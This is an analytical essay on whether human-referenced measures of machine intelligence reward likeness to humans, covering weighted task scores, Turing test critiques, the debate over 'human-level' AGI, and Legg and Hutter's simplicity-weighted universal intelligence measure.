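# The anthropocentrism objection to human-referenced measures of machine intelligence

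## How a measure of machine intelligence weights tasks

A measure of machine intelligence is a rule that turns a computer system's results on a set of tasks into a number, so that people can compare systems or track progress over time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces modern intelligence testing to 1905, when the psychologist Alfred Binet gave children thirty short tasks such as naming parts of the body and counting coins. Machines are harder to test because they may not share the tester's senses or language, and arithmetic that is hard for a person may be easy for a machine. Most tests of machines still use tasks that humans do or care about, and many compare the result with human performance. Critics object that such tests reward resemblance to humans and miss intelligence that looks different.

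The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from rewards. An *agent* is whatever takes the test, such as a program, a robot, a rat or a person pressing keys. The *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with. In each round the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter chose rewards over spoken or written instructions because a tester cannot assume that a dog or a simple program understands language.

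A coin game illustrates the set-up. Someone tosses two coins, the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. The game becomes a *task* once it has a rule for scoring a whole session. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task as an environment paired with a function that assigns a value to everything that happened in it. The agent's *score*, or performance, is the average of that value over many attempts, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

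With two fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time and scores 0.5. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, the same agent scores 0.18, while an agent that notices the bias and switches to guessing two heads approaches 0.81. Combining an agent's scores from the two versions of the game into a single figure requires deciding how much weight to give each version.

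### The weighted sum

The general form of such a measure is short. Give each task a weight *w* of zero or more, let *p* be the agent's performance on it, multiply and add:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, uses a weighted sum of a system's results on a finite list of tasks. In lecture slides on the evaluation of AI, Hernández-Orallo (2014) writes the same sum with probabilities as weights. If the weights add up to 1, the score is the expected result on a task drawn at random, where each task's weight is its probability of being drawn. The weights can therefore represent a forecast of the tasks a system will meet, or a judgement of what success at each task is worth. The two can differ, since a rare task may matter a great deal. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, is also a weighted sum,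 but it covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight.

The set of tasks together with their weights is the *task distribution*, and it can by itself determine which of two systems scores higher. Suppose we compare two systems on three tasks. Two are ordinary human work. The third is predicting the next word-fragment of arbitrary text, which engineers train language models to do but hardly anyone does for a living.

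| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a contract | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Planning a journey | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Predicting the next word-fragment | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Total with weights 0.45, 0.45, 0.10** | **0.775** | **0.405** |
| **Total with weights 0.10, 0.10, 0.80** | **0.25** | **0.79** |

Under the first weighting, A's total is 0.775 (0.405 from the contract, 0.36 from the journey and 0.01 from the prediction), and A looks nearly twice as capable as B. Under the second, B looks more than three times as capable as A, though neither system has changed. If the contract and the journey split the rest of the weight equally, B overtakes A once prediction carries more than about 0.385 of the total. With equal weights on all three tasks, A still leads, 0.6 to 0.53.

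The ranking can reverse only because each system beats the other on at least one task. If A had been better at all three, no choice of weights could have put B ahead. Disputes about weighting therefore matter most when one system is strong where the other is weak.

Changing the task weights can also change the ranking of real systems. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, gave five language models 100 office tasks, mostly involving documents, slides and spreadsheets. When every task counted equally, GLM-5.2 came first with 17.91 points and Qwen3.7-Plus second with 17.51, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers weighted each task by the time human workers had needed for it, Qwen3.7-Plus came first and GLM-5.2 fell to fourth, behind MiniMax M3, which had been last in the unweighted ranking. Weighting by the estimated market price of each task also put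 Qwen3.7-Plus first, but GLM-5.2 came third and MiniMax M3 last.

Hernández-Orallo lists two ways to combine results without weights, which are to report a system's worst result on any task or its best. In the example above, B wins on worst results, 0.3 to 0.1, and the systems tie on best results at 0.9. But the choice of tasks can still change the scores, as the weights did. Removing the prediction task, for example, raises A's worst result from 0.1 to 0.8.

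Adding up scores has its own weakness, because a high score in one area can make up for a total failure in another. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a test of ten mental abilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the test for this weakness. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system scoring 90% on processing speed collects 9 of the 100 available points even if it cannot store any new memories. This is a fair objection to adding up scores, but it leaves open which abilities belong on the list.

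### Where humans enter a measure

People can shape the formula through the list of tasks, the weights, the unit of the score, and the standard for a right answer. A *human-referenced measure* fixes at least one of these by reference to humans.

Choosing which tasks to include is the most obvious way to weight them, and perhaps the most powerful, since leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, covers sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of work on a computer. Professionals from these 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The test leaves out manual labour and tasks that depend on talking to other people. The method also excludes anything that nobody pays a human to do,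 although no one set out to exclude it.

Once the list of tasks is fixed, someone has to choose how much each task counts. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) used the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI had made public and weighted the occupations by their sector's share of GDP and their share of employment within the sector. They chose to leave wages out of the weights, reasoning sensibly that wages already set the dollar value of each task and would give well-paid occupations extra influence.

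Equal weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities 10% in order to favour breadth. But three of the ten are forms of memory (working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval), so memory carries 30% of the total and mathematics 10%. If the three were merged into one, equal weights would give memory 12.5%. The division into ten comes from a theory that psychologists built from a century of tests on people, and no fact about machines determines which of the two divisions is right. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of tests for AI systems that do office and professional work, recommends only that whoever publishes a weighted score state where the weights came from, which would at least let readers see what they are being asked to accept.

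A unit taken from humans determines what a difference between two scores means. The early intelligence quotient openly used such a unit, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, uses human working time as the unit for its "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had only about four timed attempts at a task by software engineers, and used an expert's estimate instead for 29% of the tasks. Other tests use the human pass rate, the share of people who solve an item, so "hard" means hard for people.

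Some tasks also need people to judge the answers. The rules of chess determine who has won, but no rule determines whether a legal memo is good. In GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation compared and ranked unlabelled work by humans and machines. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Zhou and colleagues instead wrote programs to check the finished files, which makes the scoring repeatable. The scoring still depends on human judgement, because experts revised the checklists behind those programs and the team adjusted the code until its marks were close enough to the experts' own.

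### Human relevance and human-likeness

These choices all bring humans into a measure, but they do not all reward the same thing. *Human relevance* is how much humans perform a task or care about its result. *Human-likeness* is similarity to humans in behaviour, in the pattern of strengths and errors, or in inner workings. A pocket calculator that totals an invoice does well on a task of high human relevance, but it does not meaningfully resemble an accountant.

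Some contests directly reward resemblance to humans. In the BotPrize, which Hernández-Orallo describes, programs and people play a shooting game against one another, and the prize goes to the player who looks most human, not the one who kills the most opponents. A program that never missed would presumably win its matches but be recognized as a program.

A measure can take all its tasks from human work without favoring machines that work the way people do. Zhou and colleagues tested several versions of one model, Kimi K2.6, on office tasks that all came from human workplaces, and scored only the finished file. A version that could work only through the screen, much as an office worker does, scored 0.78, while one that could work only by writing code that altered the files directly scored 14.41. This fits Hernández-Orallo's broader observation that the best system for a given task usually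 solves it differently from people.

Some measures fall between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues set the full score at the abilities of a well-educated adult, and they test separately for the abilities that psychologists find in humans because broader tasks might let a machine get by on "compensatory strategies". Long-term memory is an example. Reynolds notes that many models of 2025 retained nothing from one session to the next and compensated by rereading very long transcripts or looking things up in external stores. For a measure of whether the user gets the right answer, rereading is as good as remembering. On the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, however, GPT-5 scored zero out of ten for memory storage. That score may well reflect a real defect, since a system that has to reread everything will presumably fail somewhere. But because the test measures a human faculty, a machine that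 managed equally well by quite different means would lose the same ten points.

A measure that aims only at relevance can also end up measuring human-likeness. The GDPval graders judged style as well as correctness, and Patwardhan and colleagues concede that phrasing may have revealed which files came from a machine, even though they had removed the labels. If a grader marked down a sound report because it read like a machine's, the score would have reflected human-likeness a little, as well as usefulness.

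The *anthropocentrism objection* deliberately equates measuring intelligence by reference to humans with defining it as human-likeness, and concludes that human-referenced measures miss other forms of intelligence. The main reply is that removing the reference to humans doesn't solve the problem, because every measure needs a weighting and somebody has to choose it. Majumdar argues that "general" intelligence is undefined until someone specifies a task distribution. This supports the claim that every measure needs a weighting, but it does not show that the distribution has to be a human one.

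## The objection that human-weighted tests measure likeness to humans

Alan Turing raised the anthropocentrism objection against his own test. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game". In the version that became the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which.

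In one of Turing's sample exchanges for the imitation game, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The player's answer would earn no marks on an arithmetic test, but it may well help in the imitation game, because a player who gave the right total at once would look like a machine.

Turing noticed that the game was weighted against the machine. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail immediately because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Turing asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well anyway.

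Turing's answer works for his own test because he drew conclusions only from success. A machine that fails the game may still think. But most tests now produce a number, and people read a low number as a sign of little intelligence. Turing's answer does not apply to that reading, because it draws a conclusion from failure.

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates the objection with a parable about a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flying is, so they decide to certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. It is a test for "flight as practiced by a Nordic seagull". French accepted that anything that passed the Turing test would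 be intelligent, but he objected that the test detects only intelligence as humans practise it.

French thought that forbidding unfair questions would not repair the test. Some questions plainly probe unconscious associations, which he called "subcognitive". People recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog", so an interrogator could time both players on such pairs and pick out the one whose times were closer to the human average. If this were banned, she could still ask them to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Even rating dry leaves as hiding places draws on a childhood spent near piles of them. Questions about analogy and categorisation, which a test of intelligence ought to cover, depend on the same associations, so banning every such question would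 leave little except factual ones, such as what the capital of France is.

French also imagined a being like us except that its eyes were on its knees. It would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways so differently that an interrogator who asked enough questions could tell it from a human, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes is essential to intelligence. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) he called the Turing test "too hard and too anthropocentric", because a machine could pass only by duplicating a human in body, social life and behaviour.

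French believed that a machine could answer such questions as humans do only if it had experienced the world as they do. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could answer them from statistical information, and French disputed that the method worked. The objection holds whichever of them is right, because the only right answer to the "Flugblogs" question is what people tend to say. A machine that scores well on it has therefore matched humans, whether it learned to do so from physical experience or from text.

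Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, worried that the test would lead engineers to build "an artificial con artist", because to pass, a program has to hide every talent that people lack. The winning program in the Loebner competition, a contest modelled on the Turing test, was designed to mistype a word occasionally and then correct it at human typing speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative, well-made paragraphs. Hayes and Ford concluded that the test rests on "a massively anthropocentric view of the nature of intelligence". They pointed out that dogs clearly have cognition, though a dog would never win an imitation game.

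### Three versions of the objection

These complaints contain three different arguments. The first is about what intelligence means:

1. A human-referenced measure rates a system as more intelligent the more it resembles a human.
2. A system could be highly intelligent without resembling a human.
3. Therefore a human-referenced measure gives some intelligent systems the wrong rating, and measures something other than intelligence.

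The second premise is Turing's remark, and few people would reject it outright. The first premise is much stronger. It is true of the Turing test, where the interrogator judges resemblance to a human, but the argument holds only if it is also true of exams, office tasks and games.

The version about evidence leaves the meaning of "intelligence" alone:

1. A measure built on human tasks records only what affects success at tasks that humans do or care about.
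2. Some systems have competences that do not affect success at any task on the list.
3. Therefore the measure leaves some competences unrecorded.

Neither premise is about resemblance. The first is close to a description of how such a measure works, and the second is a factual claim that needs examples. To use the conclusion against a measure of intelligence, a critic must also show that the missing abilities are important enough to belong in it, since an ability that nobody has recorded may be trivial.

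The version about direction concerns the effect of measures on research:

1. Researchers build what the accepted measures reward.
2. Human-referenced measures reward the imitation of humans.
3. Imitations of humans are worth less, to science or to users, than what researchers would otherwise build.
4. Therefore human-referenced measures, once accepted, draw research away from better work.

Kaas (2023), in *Transcendence*, supports the first premise with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. For example, if we judge a bedroom's tidiness by how few clothes are on the floor, someone can score well by gluing the clothes to the walls. Kaas still values the Turing test as evidence of one kind of intelligence, and objects only to treating a pass as the goal.

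For the third premise, Hayes and Ford observe that there is no shortage of humans and that computer programs are often valuable because they are not like us. They add that the goal of imitation had led the field to disown its successes. Critics dismissed specialised programs that did their jobs well as "idiot savants", and researchers in areas such as machine vision drifted away from AI. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, likewise proposed that computers should interact with humans rather than imitate them. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* identifies a more practical defect, which is that a pass-or-fail test gives researchers no idea what partial success would look like.

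The versions about meaning and direction both depend on the premise that human-referenced measures reward resemblance. The version about evidence does not.

### The objection in the debate about AGI

Critics now direct the objection mainly at "human-level" intelligence as a definition of AGI, rather than at the Turing test. Majumdar calls the phrase a "sociological comparison" and gives two reasons why it cannot serve as a definition. First, people differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, so "the level of a human" has no fixed meaning. Second, even a representative human would not be general. Humans fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines, and they understand hints and tone in conversation only because their surroundings prepared them to.

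The first reason shows that the phrase is vague, which a tester can largely fix by saying which people took the test and under what conditions. The second is a more serious problem for anyone who treats "human-level" and "general" as synonyms, but it does not show that a test of human tasks rewards resemblance to humans. A claim such as "as accurate as these fifty accountants on these tasks" could meet Majumdar's own demand for a specified task distribution if it also stated the resources allowed.

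The claim that humans are not general set off a public dispute in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued on a podcast that "general intelligence" means human-level intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. His example was chess, at which "we suck" because humans lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

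Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is general because an architecture of that kind could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. On the chess example, he said that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but it is remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the 747.

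Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that it is circular to define generality in human terms and then hold up humans as the model of it. They ask whether Carlsen is "actually any good at chess" and answer that he is good only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. In their view, we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. They reply to Hassabis that even if brains could in principle compute anything, people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

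The two sides are partly discussing different things. Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what people manage within them. The second sense matters more for measurement, because whoever takes a test has limited time and memory. But the vast number of possible problems proves less than it seems to, because almost all of them interest no one, and it is hard to see why a test should be faulted for omitting them.

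Goldfeder and colleagues partly concede this. Their proposed goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is the ability to adapt to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and to adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility". They add the utility condition to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, but they don't define utility. They also reject the view of the AI researcher François Chollet that progress should be measured against human intelligence, and warn that "human-level" metrics could confine evaluation to "anthropocentric tasks and constraints". Yet their own definition still depends on humans in two ways, as the performers to beat and presumably as the people who find a task useful. One of their main examples is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins. People don't do this task well unaided, but biologists care a great deal about the answers,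 so it has high human relevance. The proposal is best read as a call for a wider list of tasks, with more weight on how fast a system learns them.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about existing definitions and objects in particular to news reports that rate AI systems by IQ tests and college entrance exams. Chen would define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This definition is less human-centred, but Chen still wants "intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we are comparing two machines or two people. A new definition must therefore be tested partly against ordinary judgements about people.

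Some people who make the charge of anthropocentrism still define general intelligence by human tasks. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. They used the usual definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They saw an "anthropocentric bias" in the objection that such a system would need a body, since people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio.

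Philosophers responded in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). Will Conner wrote that the charge "seems unfair", because no serious expert he knew of thinks intelligence requires a *human* body, and many are willing to credit molluscs with intelligence. As he understood it, people require a body because an intelligent system has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Daniel Story found the charge puzzling because the four had themselves defined AGI by what humans can do. Some human cognitive tasks involve moving a body, so the alien on the radio might be intelligent and still not meet that definition.

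Tim Maudlin defended a role for likeness to humans in judging machine intelligence. He argued that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right typed answers without being intelligent, so we should also consider how a machine produces its answers. Similarly, a quick glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store until we learn that people have been making imitation fruit. In his view, this is ordinary reasoning from all the available evidence, not bias.

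Whatever one thinks of embodiment, Story seems to me logically right that anyone who defines intelligence by human tasks cannot treat every appeal to human tasks as prejudice. Maudlin's point is harder to assess, because he also says that we understand intelligence from our own case and attribute it to others who are doing something "appropriately similar". He thinks a silicon-based alien would be a more plausible candidate than a present-day computer, because it would have evolved somewhat as we did. Resemblance to humans therefore does matter in his account, but as part of a judgement about causes and origins, which changing the weights on a list of tasks would not affect.

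### From human relevance to human-likeness

Chess is a good test of the premise that human-referenced measures reward resemblance. It is a human task, since people invented the game and care who wins. The best players are now programs, and by LeCun's own account they win by searching more moves than a human memory could hold. A measure that gave chess a large weight because people care about it would rank such a program above Carlsen. The program would gain nothing by playing more like him and would lose points if it copied his mistakes. Kaas similarly observes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, cannot pass the Turing test but undeniably plays chess, Go and shogi intelligently.

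In the weighted sum, human relevance determines the weight *w* on each task, while resemblance to humans could affect the score only through the performance *p*. In chess, *p* depends on the results of the games, so a person who made exactly the same moves as the program would get the same score. Weighting tasks by human relevance therefore does not by itself reward human-likeness, and the general form of the premise is false.

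The objection can still be true of a particular test in two ways. First, the scoring rule may compare answers with human behaviour. This happens in the imitation game, where the wrong sum 105621 can be a better answer than the correct 105721, and in French's rating games, where the human average is the only standard. Second, the task may be one at which only a human-like system could succeed. French believed this about the Turing test, and his argument might extend to any task that involves pleasing or persuading people, such as writing an advertising slogan.

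Hayes and Ford's discussion of the original imitation game suggests why the extension fails. In that game a man pretends to be a woman. Research had found that American women tend to use more colour words than men, so a man who had read this could use the word "magenta" without seeing or thinking about colour any differently. He would need to know about women, but he wouldn't need to be like them. Similarly, a program that writes a good slogan needs to know what people associate with the words, but it could know this without having those associations itself.

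A high enough score does imply some likeness to humans, because a system that did well at *everything* humans do would share our strengths. It would not have to share our errors or inner workings, which French's questions were designed to expose.

This failure defeats the version about meaning as a general objection, though not as an objection to the Turing test. It also weakens the version about direction. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves observe that systems can surpass humans through self-play, without imitating anyone, and researchers have used quite unhuman methods to play chess, a human game. Researchers who aim at human tasks may still neglect other tasks, but that is not the same as imitating humans, and it is harmful only if the neglected tasks matter.

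The version of the objection about evidence is unaffected. If French's islanders replaced the radar screens with a list of things seagulls do, such as crossing the bay, holding steady in a wind and landing on a ledge, a helicopter could now do well without looking like a gull. But the list would not include flying miles above the clouds, which Hayes and Ford mention as something aeroplanes do, so a machine that could do it would get no credit for it.

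A list of human tasks can miss some of a machine's abilities. We can see how good a program is at chess only because somebody invented chess. If nobody had, the program's ability to search through long sequences of moves might still have shown up in another task on the list, such as planning a route. An ability stays completely hidden only if it helps with nothing that people thought to test. The argument establishes that such abilities are possible, but we need experiments on actual systems to find out whether they exist and whether any of them matter.

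## Weighting tasks by simplicity instead of human relevance

If a list of human tasks can miss some of a machine's abilities, one remedy is to stop humans from choosing the list. The critics' main proposal is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a measure that weights tasks by simplicity.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) starts from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. The definitions differ, but most describe someone who copes with surroundings they can't fully predict. Legg and Hutter condensed them into a single definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To express this ability as a number, they had to decide which environments to include, how to score an agent in each one, and how much weight to give each one.

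### Building the measure

Legg and Hutter wanted the widest range of environments that still allowed a test. They kept only the *computable* environments, those whose probabilities a program can work out, because some conceivable environments have no finite description and no computer could run them. Computable environments can still involve chance. No program can predict a particular run of coin tosses, but a short one can assign each side a probability of one half. As far as anyone knows, the real world is also computable, since a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics.

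Which of two agents scores higher can depend on how long they are tested. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to about 900. Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate would build in one answer to which agent is better. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a rate by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time. They write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.

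The environments cannot all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and any equal weight above zero would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter decide which environments count more by using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

They illustrate this with a familiar test question that asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, because the *k*th number is 2*k*. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. We choose 10 because its rule is simpler, and test markers count it as correct for the same reason.

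Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round an intelligent player has noticed the pattern and says yes again, but this time the questioner shoots her. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer. They want a measure that rewards agents *on average* for preferring simple explanations, and giving simple environments more weight does this.

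Legg and Hutter support this step partly by appealing to human intelligence tests, which is a little awkward for a measure meant to do without them. But they also appeal to mathematical results about prediction, so their case does not depend on how people score number-series questions.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long irregular string usually has high complexity because no much shorter program can produce it. Since a program can also describe an environment, each environment μ has a complexity K(μ).

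An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. It might respond to the agent in elaborate ways, and so need a long description, but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the world works, and here each environment is such a hypothesis.

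The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of description halves it. An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of complexity 20 has a weight of about one millionth. Multiplying each expected reward by its weight and adding up gives the universal intelligence of the agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

This is the ordinary weighted sum again, with 2^(−K(μ)) as the weight and V(π, μ) as the performance.

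Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is exact even though no finite number of checks can establish that a given sequence is random.

### How particular agents score

Legg and Hutter apply the definition to several imaginary or simplified agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because chess takes many bits to describe and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter think this is the right result, because if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers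 reprogrammed it.

A very basic learning program scores higher than Deep Blue on this measure. It keeps a table of its observations, the actions it took after each one and the rewards that followed. When an observation recurs, it picks the action with the best record of rewards nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. The program would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any task.

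A learner with a longer memory does even better. For example, if an environment rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one, the best strategy is to alternate between "up" and "down". The basic learner can't discover this because its table doesn't link one action to the next, but a learner whose table covers the last two rounds can.

Looking ahead also raises an agent's score. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down in the next round. Climbing and then sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting for two rounds, but an agent that considers only its next reward will climb only by accident. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It weighs every computable environment that fits its experience and chooses the action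 with the highest expected reward, but no computer could run it.

These rankings agree with common sense, but most of them give little support to simplicity weighting in particular. The learner with a longer memory can exploit every regularity that the basic one can, and more, so it would probably score higher under many other weightings too. The comparison with Deep Blue does depend on the weights, since Deep Blue would win if chess had most of the weight.

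Deep Blue's low score also shows that the proposal only partly accounts for alien abilities. Universal intelligence covers every computable task, but it gives complex tasks very little weight. If the shortest description of a task were 1,000 bits long, perfect performance at it would add at most 2^(−1000) to the total, which no test could distinguish from zero. A machine with a strange talent for that task would get no useful credit unless the talent also helped with simpler ones. The measure therefore gives credit for simple tasks that humans ignore, but much less for complex ones.

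Legg and Hutter's measure, which weights tasks by simplicity, gives an agent no credit for resembling humans internally. They say that they don't care how an agent arrives at its actions, and that even a gigantic look-up table would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. Maudlin takes the opposite view, that we should consider how a machine produces its answers.

Legg and Hutter said it was hard to know without experiments how humans would score on the scale. They expected a human to do well in extremely simple environments, but they noted that much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. They suggested that humans might not score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms.

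Legg and Hutter claim that universal intelligence "is in no way anthropocentric", but they admit that "we have not entirely removed the problem", because the weights depend on the reference machine. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator program precedes it. Changing machines therefore adds at most the translator's length to any description, and Legg and Hutter expect this length to be small for reasonable machines. But a translator of only ten bits could change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could change how agents rank. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, but later authors proved that a bad choice of machine can have severe effects.

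The first claim is true of the formula, which contains no human task, score or judge. It is less clearly true of any number calculated from the formula, because a person must first choose the machine.

### From a definition to a usable test

The earliest usable test of this kind, the C-test, predates universal intelligence. Hernández-Orallo devised it in the late 1990s, using letter series that a computer generates and grades by complexity. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives these examples. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between two series, one moving backwards one letter at a time and the other forwards two at a time.

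The C-test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which a computer can calculate. This variant adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length. The test includes only series for which one explanation is clearly simpler than the others, so the right answer depends less on the reference machine.

People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. This is good evidence that the C-test measures something relevant in people, but it doesn't show that the test works for machines. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could score reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that C-tests capture only part of intelligence at best. Legg and Hutter objected that someone taking a C-test only watches a series and never has to act on anything.

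Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore designed an interactive "anytime" test for animals, people, machines and even extraterrestrials. The tester can stop it at any moment and still have an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test also adapts to the agent's level, so that a very weak or very strong agent does not spend most of its time in unsuitable environments.

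Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued that a tester who drew environments at random under Legg and Hutter's weighting would waste a lot of time. Many of the simplest environments give the same observation and reward forever, so every agent gets the same score in them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore admitted only environments in which the agent can always affect its total reward within a set number of moves. They also worried about environments that take too long to compute the next observation. Excluding such environments is sensible, but it gives zero weight to some that the original definition counted.

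In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated environments as random programs. They used BF, a language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and the simplicity weighting needs no separate calculation. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, and ran each remaining program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

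They tested six kinds of program, most of them on 10,000 samples. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents finished in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracked only the average reward for each action. Three variants of *Q-learning*, a standard method in which a program learns the value of each action in each situation, did better. MC-AIXI, a simplified version of AIXI that a computer can run, scored highest. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The ranking therefore depends partly on how long the tester lets the agents learn, which depends on the environment in the original definition.

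Small changes to the reference machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape, did not affect the results much. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one basic machine, though they take some comfort in its being the first they tried. They expected a simple machine like theirs to favour small abstract problems resembling IQ test puzzles. A much more complex machine, with three-dimensional space and basic physics built in, could make the weights reflect how often an agent would meet each problem in reality. That would be a useful test, but it would be closer to a measure of performance in our world than to a neutral measure over all possible tasks.

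### Humans and Q-learning on the same test

Legg and Veness tested only programs, so their results do not show how humans would rank. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tested humans and a Q-learning program in the same environments, using a simplified version of the test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed.

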